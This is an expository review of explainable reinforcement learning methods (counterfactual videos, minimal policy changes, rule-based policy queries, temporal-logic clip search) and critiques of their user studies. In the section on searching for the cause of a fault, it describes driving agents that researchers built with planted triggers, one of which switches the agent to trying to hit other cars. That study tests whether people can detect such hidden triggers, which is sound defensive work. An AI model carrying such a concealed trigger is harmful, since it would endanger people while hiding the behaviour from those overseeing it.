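Combining COViz with reward decomposition did significantly better than every other condition, while the two methods alone did not differ reliably. It makes sense that they complement each other, because reward decomposition's bars show what the agent expects and COViz's videos show what would happen. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because Amitai and colleagues describe each method alone as better than random, but guessing between two rewards should give 50%.

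In the second study, where everyone tried all three explanations, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though the combination helped people most. This is a reason for caution about preference surveys like the one with 82 people.

COViz changes only one action, and an agent can often undo it. When Amitai and colleagues selected states with large differences between Q-values, the agents returned to their original path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses a language model to interpret questions, similarly holds the alternative action for a whole time interval. It also accepts vaguer requests, such as a more "aggressive" or "conservative" agent, though the result depends partly on how the language model turns those words into numbers.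 The system can also compare the agent with a different controller, such as a simple on-off switch.

### Steering the agent into unusual states

COViz only considers states that the agent reaches by itself, plus a few steps to either side. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for showing what an agent would do in less familiar conditions. The method runs the agent, stops it at a random point, and hands control to a second policy that explores. After a fixed number of steps, the agent takes over again and the method records what it does. The agent's policy never changes, so the counterfactual is that another policy took it to an unusual state.

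The exploring policy reaches states by taking real actions, so every state it finds is reachable. Ideally, it visits all reachable states equally often. For the warehouse robot, which has eight states, one run in eight would then start from 111. Ten recorded runs would have a 74% chance of including at least one that starts there, compared with 5% for ten moments picked at random from the robot's normal operation.

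Frost and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four connected rooms, with an agent that had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten videos, then chose which of three continuations showed what the agent would do when it started in the unfamiliar room. Ten people saw each type of video. Those who saw random runs from the familiar room were right 4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those who saw the moments when the agent was most certain of its action and 36.4% for those who saw the counterfactual runs. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the other groups, but barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

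The scores far below chance are more useful. One of the wrong options showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had only seen the agent succeed probably expected it to keep succeeding. The counterfactual runs seem to have prevented this false impression without giving people a correct one. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state, and the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant differences.

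The test conditions also favoured the method, because the grid was simple enough for Frost and colleagues to write the exploring policy by hand. In a complex environment, the explorer would have to learn its policy, and it might miss the same rare states that the agent missed in training.

### The smallest change to a policy

Instead of changing an action, COUNTERPOL changes the whole policy. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what minimal change would make the agent's average return rise or fall to a chosen level. The new policy is

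π_cf = argmin |J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

J(π) is the policy's average return, and R_target is the return the user wants. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new action probabilities are from those of the original policy π₀, and k sets the weight on this distance. The formula has the same structure as the one for counterfactual states, with a policy in place of a state and a target return in place of a target action.

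The program runs the current policy several times to estimate its return, then uses gradients to adjust the network. If the return is too low, it makes actions that led to high returns more likely, and if it is too high, it does the reverse. The second term penalizes distance from the original policy, π₀, sometimes so strongly that the policy never reaches the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace π₀ with the current policy after every five or ten adjustments. This lets the policy reach the target, but the penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the policy, so the final result may not be the smallest change from the original.

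They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, the procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a standard family of training methods that improve a policy in small steps. In that case, the explanation is the policy the agent would reach with more training.

In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, COUNTERPOL reliably reached its target returns. Policies that started with returns of 236, 368 and 500 all ended within 7 points of targets of 50, 250 and 450. The program stops only when it is within 10 points of the target, so these results confirm that the search works but don't show that its output explains anything. Deshmukh and colleagues report that closer targets need fewer updates, but there are exceptions. Going from 368 to 250 took about 1,340 rounds of updates, while going from 368 to 50 took 108.

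In the videos, an agent learning to land a spacecraft started slowly, dropped quickly and came down near the right-hand flag. With a higher target return, it descended more evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a lower target, it landed even further right. A two-legged walker that knelt on one leg stood more upright when the target was high and knelt more when it was low. In both cases, a viewer can see which behaviors go with better or worse performance.

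The method produces another neural network rather than a list of differences, so someone still has to find the states where the two policies differ. A slightly better warehouse robot that behaved differently only in state 111 would be a very informative counterfactual, but videos of normal operation would rarely include that state. Deshmukh and colleagues did not test whether users learn anything from comparing the policies.

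### Better outcomes with continuous actions

Many agents choose an amount, such as a dose of insulin or the thrust of an engine, so there is no short list of alternative actions to try. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that would have earned more reward than the recorded one while differing from it as little as possible. They define the distance between the sequences as

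D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where aᵢ is the recorded action at step i, a′ᵢ is the alternative and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to the distance. Giving 0.02 units where the agent gave none adds 0.02/δ, which is 2 if δ is 0.01. The measure therefore favours adjusting large doses over adding new ones.

An earlier method, in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), instead allows at most k actions to differ from the recorded ones. This works for actions chosen from a list, but with continuous actions a tiny adjustment would count as much as a large one.

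Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximise the return minus λD, where D is the distance and λ is its weight. This makes a higher return a preference rather than a requirement, so the program has to check afterwards whether the return rose. Users can also fix the action in certain states. In one example, a simulated diabetes patient's recorded treatment earned a reward of 12.8 over an hour. An alternative at a distance of 1.13 earned 13.7 while following a rule to inject 0.03 units whenever blood glucose fell below 100 mg/dL.

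The program succeeded on a test case if at least one of several attempts beat the recorded run. In the spacecraft game, it succeeded in 81% of cases, but rerunning the original policy without searching for better actions also succeeded in 61%. When the user required the engines to stay off at low sideways speeds, the program's success rate fell to 31%. Dong and colleagues did not run a user study. In AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), Dong adds that the program gets feedback on the distance only at the end of each run, which makes it harder to tell which actions to change when runs are long.

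All these alternatives aim for a higher total reward. A user of the warehouse robot may care more about avoiding one particular event. *ACTER* (2024) lets the user define a failure and then finds several different action sequences that would have prevented it. In state 111, either waiting or charging would have prevented the failure.

### Separating the action from luck

When a simulation involves chance, a second run can turn out better for reasons unrelated to the change the user asked about, as the 61% success rate for simply rerunning a policy suggests. Suppose people jump out of the robot's way 60% of the time. A single simulated run from state 111 would then probably show no collision, while ten runs would include at least one collision 99% of the time. Showing how often each outcome occurs is safer than showing one video for each action.

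Another solution is to keep chance events the same for both actions. If the person jumped aside in the recorded run, the program assumes they also do so in the alternative run, unless the change of action would affect that. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to predict alternative outcomes in this way, starting from what actually happened. They use the predictions to train agents, not to explain them, but the same reasoning applies to explanations. This kind of comparison estimates what would have happened on one occasion, while repeated runs show what usually happens. The usual outcome matters more for deciding whether the warehouse robot is safe, because a person who jumped aside once may not do so again.

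Every method that shows counterfactual outcomes needs a way to generate them, but the methods differ in what else they need and in who or what chooses the alternative action or policy.

| Method | What picks the alternative | What must be available |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | The user's question | Q-values, a given or learned simulator, classifiers for the concepts |
| COViz | The agent's second-best action | A simulator that can reload a saved state, Q-values |
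| Frost and colleagues | An exploring policy | A simulator and a policy that explores it well |
| COUNTERPOL | An optimiser, given the user's target return | A simulator, gradients of the policy network, action probabilities |
| Dong and colleagues | An optimiser, given recorded runs and any fixed rules | A simulator and its rewards, but no access to the agent's network |

### When a contrast helps

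All of these methods assume that people understand an agent better by comparing it with an alternative. People often explain things to each other this way. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested the assumption for whole policies by comparing two kinds of decision tree. A complete tree gives the agent's action in every state. A contrastive tree gives the action only where it differs from a policy the user already knows. Elsewhere it reads "same as Alice", where Alice is a fictional player who follows the known policy.

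Participants first memorised Alice's policy: move up in the lower half of a maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked. They then used a tree to predict another player's action. Small trees had four or five endpoints and a depth of 3, while large trees had nine or ten endpoints and a depth of 5. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who were fairly comfortable with the task.

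| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers with | Rated easier | Correct: complete | Correct: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no significant difference | complete | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | complete | complete | 83% | 72% |
| large | small | no significant difference | no significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| large | large | complete | no significant difference | 90% | 80% |

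The contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, and none of the differences in accuracy were significant. Its best accuracy was 92% against 84%, when it was the smaller of the two. Participants are unlikely to have done no better because they forgot Alice's policy, since 98% recalled it correctly when asked halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind takes extra effort, so a contrastive explanation has to be short enough to make up for it.

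Contrastive explanations may still help when the complete description is much longer than those tested. Suppose the warehouse manager knows the rule "charge if the battery is low, otherwise wait for people, otherwise go". A contrastive explanation would need only one line, saying that the robot follows this rule except in state 111, where it goes. That saves little when the complete table has eight rows, but with thirty predicates, a short list of exceptions might be the only description short enough for anyone to read in full.

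The study also tested only one kind of contrast. Participants had to remember the alternative policy, whereas COViz shows both futures on the screen. The study's trees also described what the agent does without showing any consequences. The results are therefore evidence against making users compare policies from memory, but they provide little evidence about whether seeing two outcomes side by side would help.

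## Answering "when", "why not" and "what" questions with rules

Counterfactual methods start from a particular state, so they don't help a warehouse manager who doesn't know to look at state 111. A policy query starts from a question about behaviour. The manager can ask "When do you charge?" and get a rule that covers all the states in which the robot charges, including ones the manager wouldn't have thought to check.

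*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a method for answering "when", "why not" and "what" questions about a robot's behaviour. Hayes and Shah developed it because even people who can inspect a robot's control code may learn little about its behaviour from it. They applied the method to controllers that used conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning. It works with these different kinds of controller because it only needs a record of which actions the controller took in which states.

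### From recorded states to a sentence

The program records the agent at work and describes each state with predicates that a person chose in advance. It matches the user's question to a template such as "When do you [action]?" and sorts the recorded states into those where the agent took that action and those where it didn't. It then looks for a short Boolean formula (predicates joined by "and", "or" and "not") that is true in every state in the first group and false in every state in the second, and uses a language template to turn the formula into a sentence.

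The program finds the formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which Willard Quine published in 1952 and Edward McCluskey extended in 1956. The algorithm repeatedly merges states that differ in a single digit. The warehouse robot charges in 100, 101 and 110. Merging 100 with 101 gives 10–, where the dash means that the parcel makes no difference, and merging 100 with 110 gives 1–0, where the person makes no difference. The program can't merge these two terms because their dashes are in different places. It then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers all the matches. Only 10– covers 101 and only 1–0 covers 110, so it keeps both. The program therefore answers that the robot charges when the battery is low and there is no person or no parcel.

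This answer is right for all eight states, and it may lead the manager to the defect by making them wonder why a person and a parcel together should stop the robot from charging. To find out what the robot does instead, the manager could ask "When do you go?" The robot goes when the battery is fine and the aisle is clear. The defect is that it also goes when the battery is low, a person is in the aisle and it has a parcel.

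### States missing from the recording

Both answers depend on a recording that includes state 111. The robot spends 0.5% of its time there, so even a random sample of 500 steps has about an 8% chance of missing it. If that happens, the program has to handle a state that is neither a match nor a non-match.

One option is to treat 111 as a "don't care", a term from circuit design for an input that never occurs, so the circuit's output for it doesn't matter. The algorithm can include a don't-care state in the formula whenever this makes the formula shorter. Here it can also merge 110 and 111 into 11–, then merge that with 10– to get 1––. This covers every match, so the answer shrinks to "battery low". The other option is to treat 111 as a non-match, which gives the longer answer again.

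In software, this choice can amount to including or omitting a single number. Dick's (2008) Python version of the algorithm takes matches, non-matches and don't-care states as separate inputs. The charging states, read as binary numbers, are 4, 5 and 6, and whether the user gets a hint of the defect depends on whether 7 is in the don't-care list.

| Recording | When does it charge? | When does it wait? | When does it go? |
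|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states | Battery low, and either no person or no parcel | Battery fine, person | Battery fine, no person; or battery low, person and parcel |
| 111 missing, treated as "don't care" | Battery low | Battery fine, person | Battery fine, no person |
| 111 missing, treated as a non-match | Battery low, and either no person or no parcel | Battery fine, person | Battery fine, no person |

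The "don't care" answers add up to the rule that the manager would expect: charge if the battery is low, otherwise wait for people, otherwise go. They are short and cover every state, but they are wrong about the state that matters, 111, in which the battery is low and both a person and a parcel are present. If 111 is treated as a non-match instead, none of the three answers covers it, and a manager who noticed the gap would have a reason to test that case.

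The gap isn't evidence of a defect, though. The program would give the same three answers if the robot charged perfectly well in 111, because it has no record of that state. Treating every unrecorded state as a non-match would also be impractical for larger problems. With thirty predicates, a recording would contain a tiny fraction of the billion or so possible states, and the formula might become little more than a list of recorded states. Don't-care states allow a short rule to generalise. A sensible compromise would be to keep the short answer and add a warning about the unrecorded cases it covers, such as "battery low (never observed with both a person and a parcel)".

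### Questions about teams

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to teams in which one central policy chooses every agent's actions. The formulas are much longer for teams because each agent has its own copy of every predicate. For example, three robots with six predicates each give 18 variables.

In one of their examples, a drone can rescue a victim only with a ground robot's help. Hayes and Shah's method, applied directly to this team, produces the answer that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot doesn't detect the fire, or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, and the answer leaves out the need for a second robot.

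Boggess and colleagues fix this with relevance filters. For each action, someone who knows the task lists the relevant agents and predicates and the combinations of actions that cooperation requires. The program ignores everything else, and it counts a state as a match only if the drone and a ground robot both take part in the rescue. The answers are shorter and mention the cooperation, but the information about cooperation comes from the person who wrote the filter. A filter can also hide a defect. If its author decided that only the battery matters for charging, the program would discard the two predicates that reveal the warehouse robot's error.

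For a "why not" question, the only match is the state in question, and the non-matches are the states in which the agents do take the action. If the manager asks why the warehouse robot doesn't charge in 111, the program compares 111 with 100, 101 and 110. With all other states as don't-cares, the answer is that there is a person in the aisle and the robot has a parcel. If the manager asks why it doesn't wait, the program compares 111 with 010 and 011, and the answer is that the battery is low. Both answers correctly describe how the states differ, but the second sounds like a good reason for an error.

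Both methods answer "what" questions without a formula. The unfiltered method lists every action the agents took under the given condition, while the filtered one reports only the most frequent relevant action. Boggess and colleagues prefer the shorter answer, but the list is more useful for the warehouse robot. When a person is in the aisle, the filtered answer is that the robot will most likely wait, which it does 86% of the time. The list also includes "charge" and "go", and "go" should alarm any reader.

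The filters made the method much faster. Without them, the program was still working on "when" and "why not" questions about a team of four search-and-rescue robots after an hour, when the researchers stopped it. With them, the slowest answer took about 4 seconds, for a warehouse with 19 robots.

In a study, 116 participants read the answers and then predicted what the robots would do on a map. They got 5.2 out of 6 questions right with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, guessing would give about 2.4, so the unfiltered answers seem not to have helped. This makes them a weak baseline, and the study had no group without explanations.

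The reliability of these answers depends on the recording. The program builds them from a simplified graph of recorded states. Every transition in the graph occurred at least once, but the graph can't show what the team would do in states it never reached. The published algorithm sorts only recorded states into matches and non-matches, which suggests that it treats unrecorded states as don't-cares. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) is therefore too generous in calling the answers reliable because they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour.

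### Asking about a sequence of tasks

Users may also want to know why a team doesn't follow a different plan. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, answer questions of this kind, such as why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle first and leave robot II to put out the fire by itself afterwards. The user specifies some tasks, who should do them and in what order, and the program checks whether the policy could ever produce that sequence. It first translates the plan into temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time:

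P>0[◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ …))]

Here τ₁ is the first task in the plan, completed by the robots the user named, and τ₂ is the next. The symbol ∧ means "and", ◇ means "eventually", and P>0 means that the probability is above zero. The formula is therefore true if the team has any chance of completing τ₁ and later τ₂, and so on. A program called a model checker searches the graph of recorded behaviour for a path that satisfies the formula.

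If the program finds no such path, the recording may have missed one, so it collects more data before answering. It runs the policy from the recorded states that got furthest through the user's plan, giving priority to those with the fewest samples. In the experiments, it did this ten times, for up to 50 steps each time.

The same idea could help with the charging question. Before answering "battery low", a program could detect that it has no record of 111 and start extra runs from 011, where the robot is carrying a parcel and waiting for a person to leave. If the battery ran low before the person left, the defect would appear.

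If there is still no path, the program finds the first task that fails and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to compare the states where the team completed that task with all the others. The program then reports the condition closest to the user's plan, corrects the plan accordingly and checks again, until it has explained every failure. In one example, the user's plan has robots I and II remove the obstacle first and robot I rescue the victim alone. The program reports that the team must fight the fire before it removes the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the rescue.

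"Must" seems too strong for this evidence, because if the team always fought the fire first, the program would give the same answer whether the fire blocked the way or the policy had merely learned to do things in that order. When the team never completed the task, the program gives a more cautious answer, reporting only that no observed sample contains it. Boggess and colleagues also claim that the policy can carry out any plan the program finds feasible. This seems too strong as well, because each node in the graph stands for many real states, and a path might combine steps from different runs that could never follow one another.

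The program took between 0.8 seconds and about two minutes per question in tests with up to nine agents. In a user study, 88 people read why one plan would fail and then judged whether another plan was feasible. They averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with the program's explanations and 0.6 with those from a method adapted from earlier work, which explained only the first failure. Some questions required knowing about the later failures, so a large gap was to be expected. But 0.6 is also lower than the 2 that guessing between yes and no would give on average. Some participants may have answered "not sure", but others probably assumed that a plan was feasible once it avoided the one problem they had read about, so the incomplete explanation may have been worse than none.

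### What must happen and what may need to happen

Robots that each follow their own policy see only their immediate surroundings and share no clock, so the recordings may not show whether one robot finished task B before or after two others finished task C. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) include this uncertainty in the answer.

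Their program converts each run into a Hasse diagram, a graph that shows only the parts of the task order that the recordings establish. To answer "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", it finds C in each diagram and checks which other tasks are known to come before or after it. It lists tasks whose position relative to C is unknown in an "uncertainty dictionary". The program then describes the points in the diagrams with true-or-false features, such as "task A completed", and runs the Quine–McCluskey algorithm as before. It sets uncertain features to true, so the answer is more likely to include an unnecessary condition than to miss a real one.

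The final sentence uses "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones. In the example, agents 2 and 4 must each complete C, which only repeats the question, someone must complete A, and B may also need to be completed. "Why not" answers use the same labels. For "What do the agents do after C?", the program lists tasks that come directly after C in the diagrams as certain and tasks with no known order relative to C as possible.

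These labels express uncertainty about the order of events, but not about behaviour missing from the recordings. A single robot's log is completely ordered, so every condition in an answer about the warehouse robot would be labelled "must". If the recording lacked state 111, the manager could not tell from the wording.

Boggess and colleagues compared their method's answers to "when" questions with those from Hayes and Shah's method, which they applied to each agent separately before combining the results. The table shows the number of conditions in the answers for the largest version of each test environment.

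| Environment | Agents | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions in the baseline's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food collection | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer is unusable because it lists 153 things that may or may not need to happen first. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working so independently that the recordings contain little information about the order of their tasks. It's also possible that the task has no prerequisites, because one delivery rarely depends on another. In that case, "nothing has to happen first" would have been a better answer, but the method can't distinguish a task with no prerequisites from one whose prerequisites it couldn't establish.

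The number of features also limits the method. In the worst case, the computation needed to minimise the formula grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/ln n, where n is the number of relevant features, so each extra feature roughly triples it. The expression comes to about 25 for three features and about 60 trillion for thirty. Every answer in the tests took less than a second, but the program had already used domain knowledge to select the relevant features.

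Boggess and colleagues then tested the explanations on 21 people, using a smaller search-and-rescue scenario with four robots and four tasks. Each person answered two questions of each type with each method. The new method led to significantly more correct answers for all three question types. In the table, t is the test statistic and d is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

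| Question type | What participants had to do | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Read the conditions for a task and make a prediction about a map | 9.65 | 2.16 |
| Why not | Read why a task failed on one map and predict the result on another | 13.23 | 2.96 |
| What | Predict which tasks could come next | 12.05 | 2.69 |

Values of d above 0.8 usually count as large, but here they mainly reflect how consistent the improvement was from person to person. There were two questions of each type, so no one's score could rise by more than 2. Participants also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust, and did not take longer to answer.

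However, the questions favoured the new method. At least one offered "Maybe" as an answer, and another asked for every task that could come next, while the baseline's explanations never mentioned possibilities. The study therefore shows that people can use information about uncertainty, at least in a short answer. It didn't test whether they could use 153 "may" conditions.

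## Searching an agent's recorded behaviour by query

Another way to answer a query is to search recordings of the agent and play the moments that match. These can show what led up to an action and what followed, whereas a rule such as "the robot charges when the battery is low" gives only the conditions for the action. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system of the same name that works this way. The user specifies a situation, watches up to four matching video clips, and then refines the query or tries another.

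### From free text to menus

The program runs the agent in a simulator and records its trajectories. Someone who knows the task then chooses the predicates and writes a short function for each one. For a driving agent, the function for "lane 1" checks whether the car's position is within a certain range. The program applies these functions to every recorded state, so no one has to label the states by hand. It treats the agent as a black box and doesn't require access to the agent's rewards or the workings of its network.

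In early pilot studies, participants could type whatever they wanted to see. For Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, their requests included "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can jump longer". A program can't search for either until someone decides how many steps count as taking time, or what the jump should be longer than. Amitai and colleagues then tried a template with text boxes for the start state, the end state and any forbidden actions. People wrote clearer queries this way, and the final version replaced the text boxes with drop-down menus, which also prevented typing errors.

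In the driving version, the user can choose the car's lane and its position relative to other cars at the start and end of the clip, and can add a constraint on what happens in between. There are 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 constraints, which makes 30,000 possible queries. The Frogger version allows about 10.9 billion. In both versions, users can only combine features that the designer thought of. When asked what was missing from the driving version, participants mostly wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars.

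### "Eventually", "always" and "until"

The program translates the menu choices into a formula of linear temporal logic over finite traces, a temporal logic for sequences that end. The logic's main operators are F ("eventually", also written ◇), G ("always") and U ("until"). The table applies them to short recordings of the warehouse robot. Each state is written in the order LPC (low battery, person, parcel).

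| Formula | Meaning | Satisfied by | Not satisfied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| F P | Eventually, there is a person in the aisle | 000, 001, 011 | 000, 001, 001 |
| G C | The robot always has a parcel | 001, 011, 111 | 001, 001, 000 |
| C U L | The robot has a parcel until the battery is low | 001, 011, 111 | 001, 000, 100 |

In ASQ-IT's version of "until", the first condition must still hold when the second becomes true. The operator X means "at the next step".

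Suppose the user picks a start condition s, an end condition e and a feature c that must change along the way. The program builds the formula

(s ∧ c) ∧ F¬c ∧ FG e

where ¬ means "not". The clip must start with s and c both true, c must be false at some point, and e must be true at the end. The last part works because "eventually always" can only mean "at the last step" when a sequence is finite. If c must stay the same, the formula is (s ∧ c) ∧ X(c U e) instead. Users never see these formulas.

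### Finding the warehouse robot's defect

The program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one step at a time and tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. The program reads the recording forward until it reaches the end of a matching clip, reads backward to find where the clip starts, then continues from the step after the clip. Search time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording. Averaged over ten queries, building the automaton took 1.16 seconds, searching took 0.19 seconds and making the videos took 0.39 seconds.

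The Frogger version includes the agent's actions among its predicates. With the same addition, the warehouse manager could enter "eventually, a person is in the aisle and the robot goes", or F(P ∧ go). The robot only does this in state 111, so every match shows the defect. A recording of 10,000 steps would contain about 50 matches, and the manager could find them without suspecting that the battery or the parcel is involved.

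Choosing "no person" as the start condition would also show what led up to the mistake. Suppose part of the recording is

000 (go), 001 (go), 011 (wait), 111 (go)

The program reads forward to the fourth step, where the robot moves while a person is in the aisle, and then back to the second, the most recent step when the aisle was clear. The resulting clip shows the robot carrying a parcel, stopping for a person, and then driving at them when its battery runs low. A rule would give the conditions for the mistake but not this order of events.

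The manager could then narrow down the cause by searching for clips in which the robot drives at a person while its battery is good, and for clips in which it does so without a parcel. Both searches would find nothing, so the defect seems to require both a low battery and a parcel. These empty results are fairly good evidence, because the robot spends 12% of its time with a person in the aisle and a good battery, and 1.5% with a person, a low battery and no parcel.

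### When a search finds nothing

If the recording didn't include state 111, the first query would also return nothing, and the manager might conclude that the robot never drives at people. An empty result can mean either that the agent never behaves that way or that the recording doesn't include the situations where it does.

One way to tell these apart is to search for the situation without the action. If no clips have a low battery, a person and a parcel together, the recording can't show what the robot would do there. If there are such clips but the robot always waits in them, the empty result is stronger evidence that it wouldn't take the action. Checking each situation is easy when only four states include a person. With thirty predicates there would be more than 500 million such states, so it would help if the program reported which combinations it had never recorded.

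Recording more trajectories also helps. Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) point out in *ASQ-IT*, an earlier paper on the system, that the program can then retrieve more clips. But ordinary runs mostly add more of the agent's common behaviour, so an exploring policy like the one Frost and colleagues used would be a better source of unusual states.

Users can also misunderstand what the search returns. One participant in a study of ASQ-IT added a destination lane to a query to challenge the agent and perhaps see it crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that the system only shows clips that satisfy the whole query, so it would leave out any attempt that failed to reach the lane.

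### Testing whether people understand the menus

Amitai and colleagues tested the driving version on 40 people recruited online but excluded two for finishing unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions with four options each. They matched a video to a query in two questions, a written description to a query in two, and a query to a written description in two.

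Participants did significantly better than chance on every question, and about 90% were right on four of the six. Two misunderstandings caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people confused being behind a car with being in front of one, and others ignored the constraint on what happens during the clip. The second mistake matters more, because without the constraint a query only describes the first and last frames.

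Participants rated the system's effectiveness above neutral and its efficiency as neutral. Many found it confusing at first and easier after some practice. Amitai and colleagues conclude that people without training in logic can express behaviour as formal queries, but the test only required participants to recognise the right query among four. Thinking of a useful query is harder, and the second study tests that better.

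### Searching for the cause of a fault

In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for faults that the researchers had planted in driving agents. Each agent drove normally until a trigger event switched it to a different policy. Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, a policy summary method that selects clips of important moments. They saw 40 varied clips, with the most important first, but could not search for others.

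The first task was to pick, from a list of four, what triggered the agent's switch to a policy that favoured the top lane. All eight ASQ-IT users found the right answer by searching for each candidate in turn, and for six of them it was obvious as soon as they saw the matching clips. The HIGHLIGHTS users saw only the candidates that happened to appear in their videos, and they based their answers mainly on which ones they had seen most often.

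In the second task, the students watched two videos of another agent and suggested what made it start trying to hit other cars. The trigger was the agent being in lane 2 while another car was in the lane below it on the screen. In the third task, the students tested their ideas with their assigned system and gave a final answer. In both tasks, the exact trigger scored 3 points, a partly correct answer scored 1, and an unrelated one scored 0. In the second task, a student could also score 2 for including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

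| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before using the system | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after using the system | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |
| People who revised their hypotheses | 6 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched in the third task | 30 | 47 |

Four of the six ASQ-IT users who revised their hypotheses improved their scores and the other two kept the same score, whereas three HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the correct trigger for a broader, partly correct one. One of these three explained that watching the same behaviour a hundred times wouldn't help, because the aim was to refute a hypothesis. Refuting one requires clips that show the suspected trigger without the fault, or the fault without the trigger, and a fixed set of videos may not include any.

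The scores are weaker evidence than this explanation. If the two systems were equally useful, at least four of the five exact answers would still come from the ASQ-IT group about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, so its scores could fall further. Three of its five members began with 2 points, a score that wasn't available for the final answer, so they could only rise to 3 or drop to 1 or 0. Only one ASQ-IT user began with 2 points.

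The task also suited ASQ-IT, because both halves of the trigger were options in the menus and participants knew there was a fault to find. Some ASQ-IT users suspected the agent's speed was responsible, which they couldn't have searched for directly. A manager who has no reason to suspect the warehouse robot might never search for clips of it driving at people. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a summary such as HIGHLIGHTS and then using queries to investigate whatever looks odd, though that would help only if the summary included something odd.

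### Stopping to ask about one decision

ASQ-IT shows what the agent did but leaves the user to work out why. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) presents a system for a clone of Super Mario Bros. in which the user can pause a long video at any point and ask about the agent's choice of action. The system answers with sentences based on templates. Users can also tell the agent how they would like it to behave through these templates, so they can diagnose a problem and help to repair it in the same conversation. However, they first have to find the right moment in the video. Amitai and colleagues therefore see the two systems as complementary, with ASQ-IT finding the clip and the other system answering questions about it.

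*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presents PolicyExplainer, which shows the Q-values for a state as coloured squares. Users click on the agent's preferred action to ask why the agent chose it, and drag from there to another action to ask why the agent didn't take that one instead. They click on an action's icon to ask when the agent takes it.

The program answers these questions using a decision tree that it trains to copy the policy. To answer "why", it lists the conditions on the tree path that leads to the action. To answer "why not", it finds the closest state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the conditions for both. To answer "when", it finds the branches that end in that action and shows the three that cover the most states.

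For the warehouse robot, an exact tree has only two branches that end in "go". One covers the two states with a good battery and a clear aisle, and the other covers state 111, so the answer to "When do you go?" would include the defect. With thirty predicates there might be dozens of such branches, and an answer that listed only the three largest would probably leave out a rare exception.

Mishra and colleagues made the trees detailed enough to match the policy in at least 99% of states. They could do this because they had a complete list of states and actions for each task. The largest task had 10,368 states, so a tree with 99% fidelity could still differ from the policy in about 100 of them.

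Ten computer science students with little or no experience with reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with text answers from Hayes and Shah's method. They studied both systems' explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions until they thought they understood them.

| Question | Average time with PolicyExplainer | Average time with text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
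| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The times for text exclude several trials in which students gave up, so they make the text look better than it was. Students rated PolicyExplainer as significantly easier to understand and more helpful for gaining trust, but in the trials they finished, they interpreted the explanation correctly with either system. The pictures therefore made the explanations less tiring to read, but the study didn't test whether people could then predict what the taxi would do.

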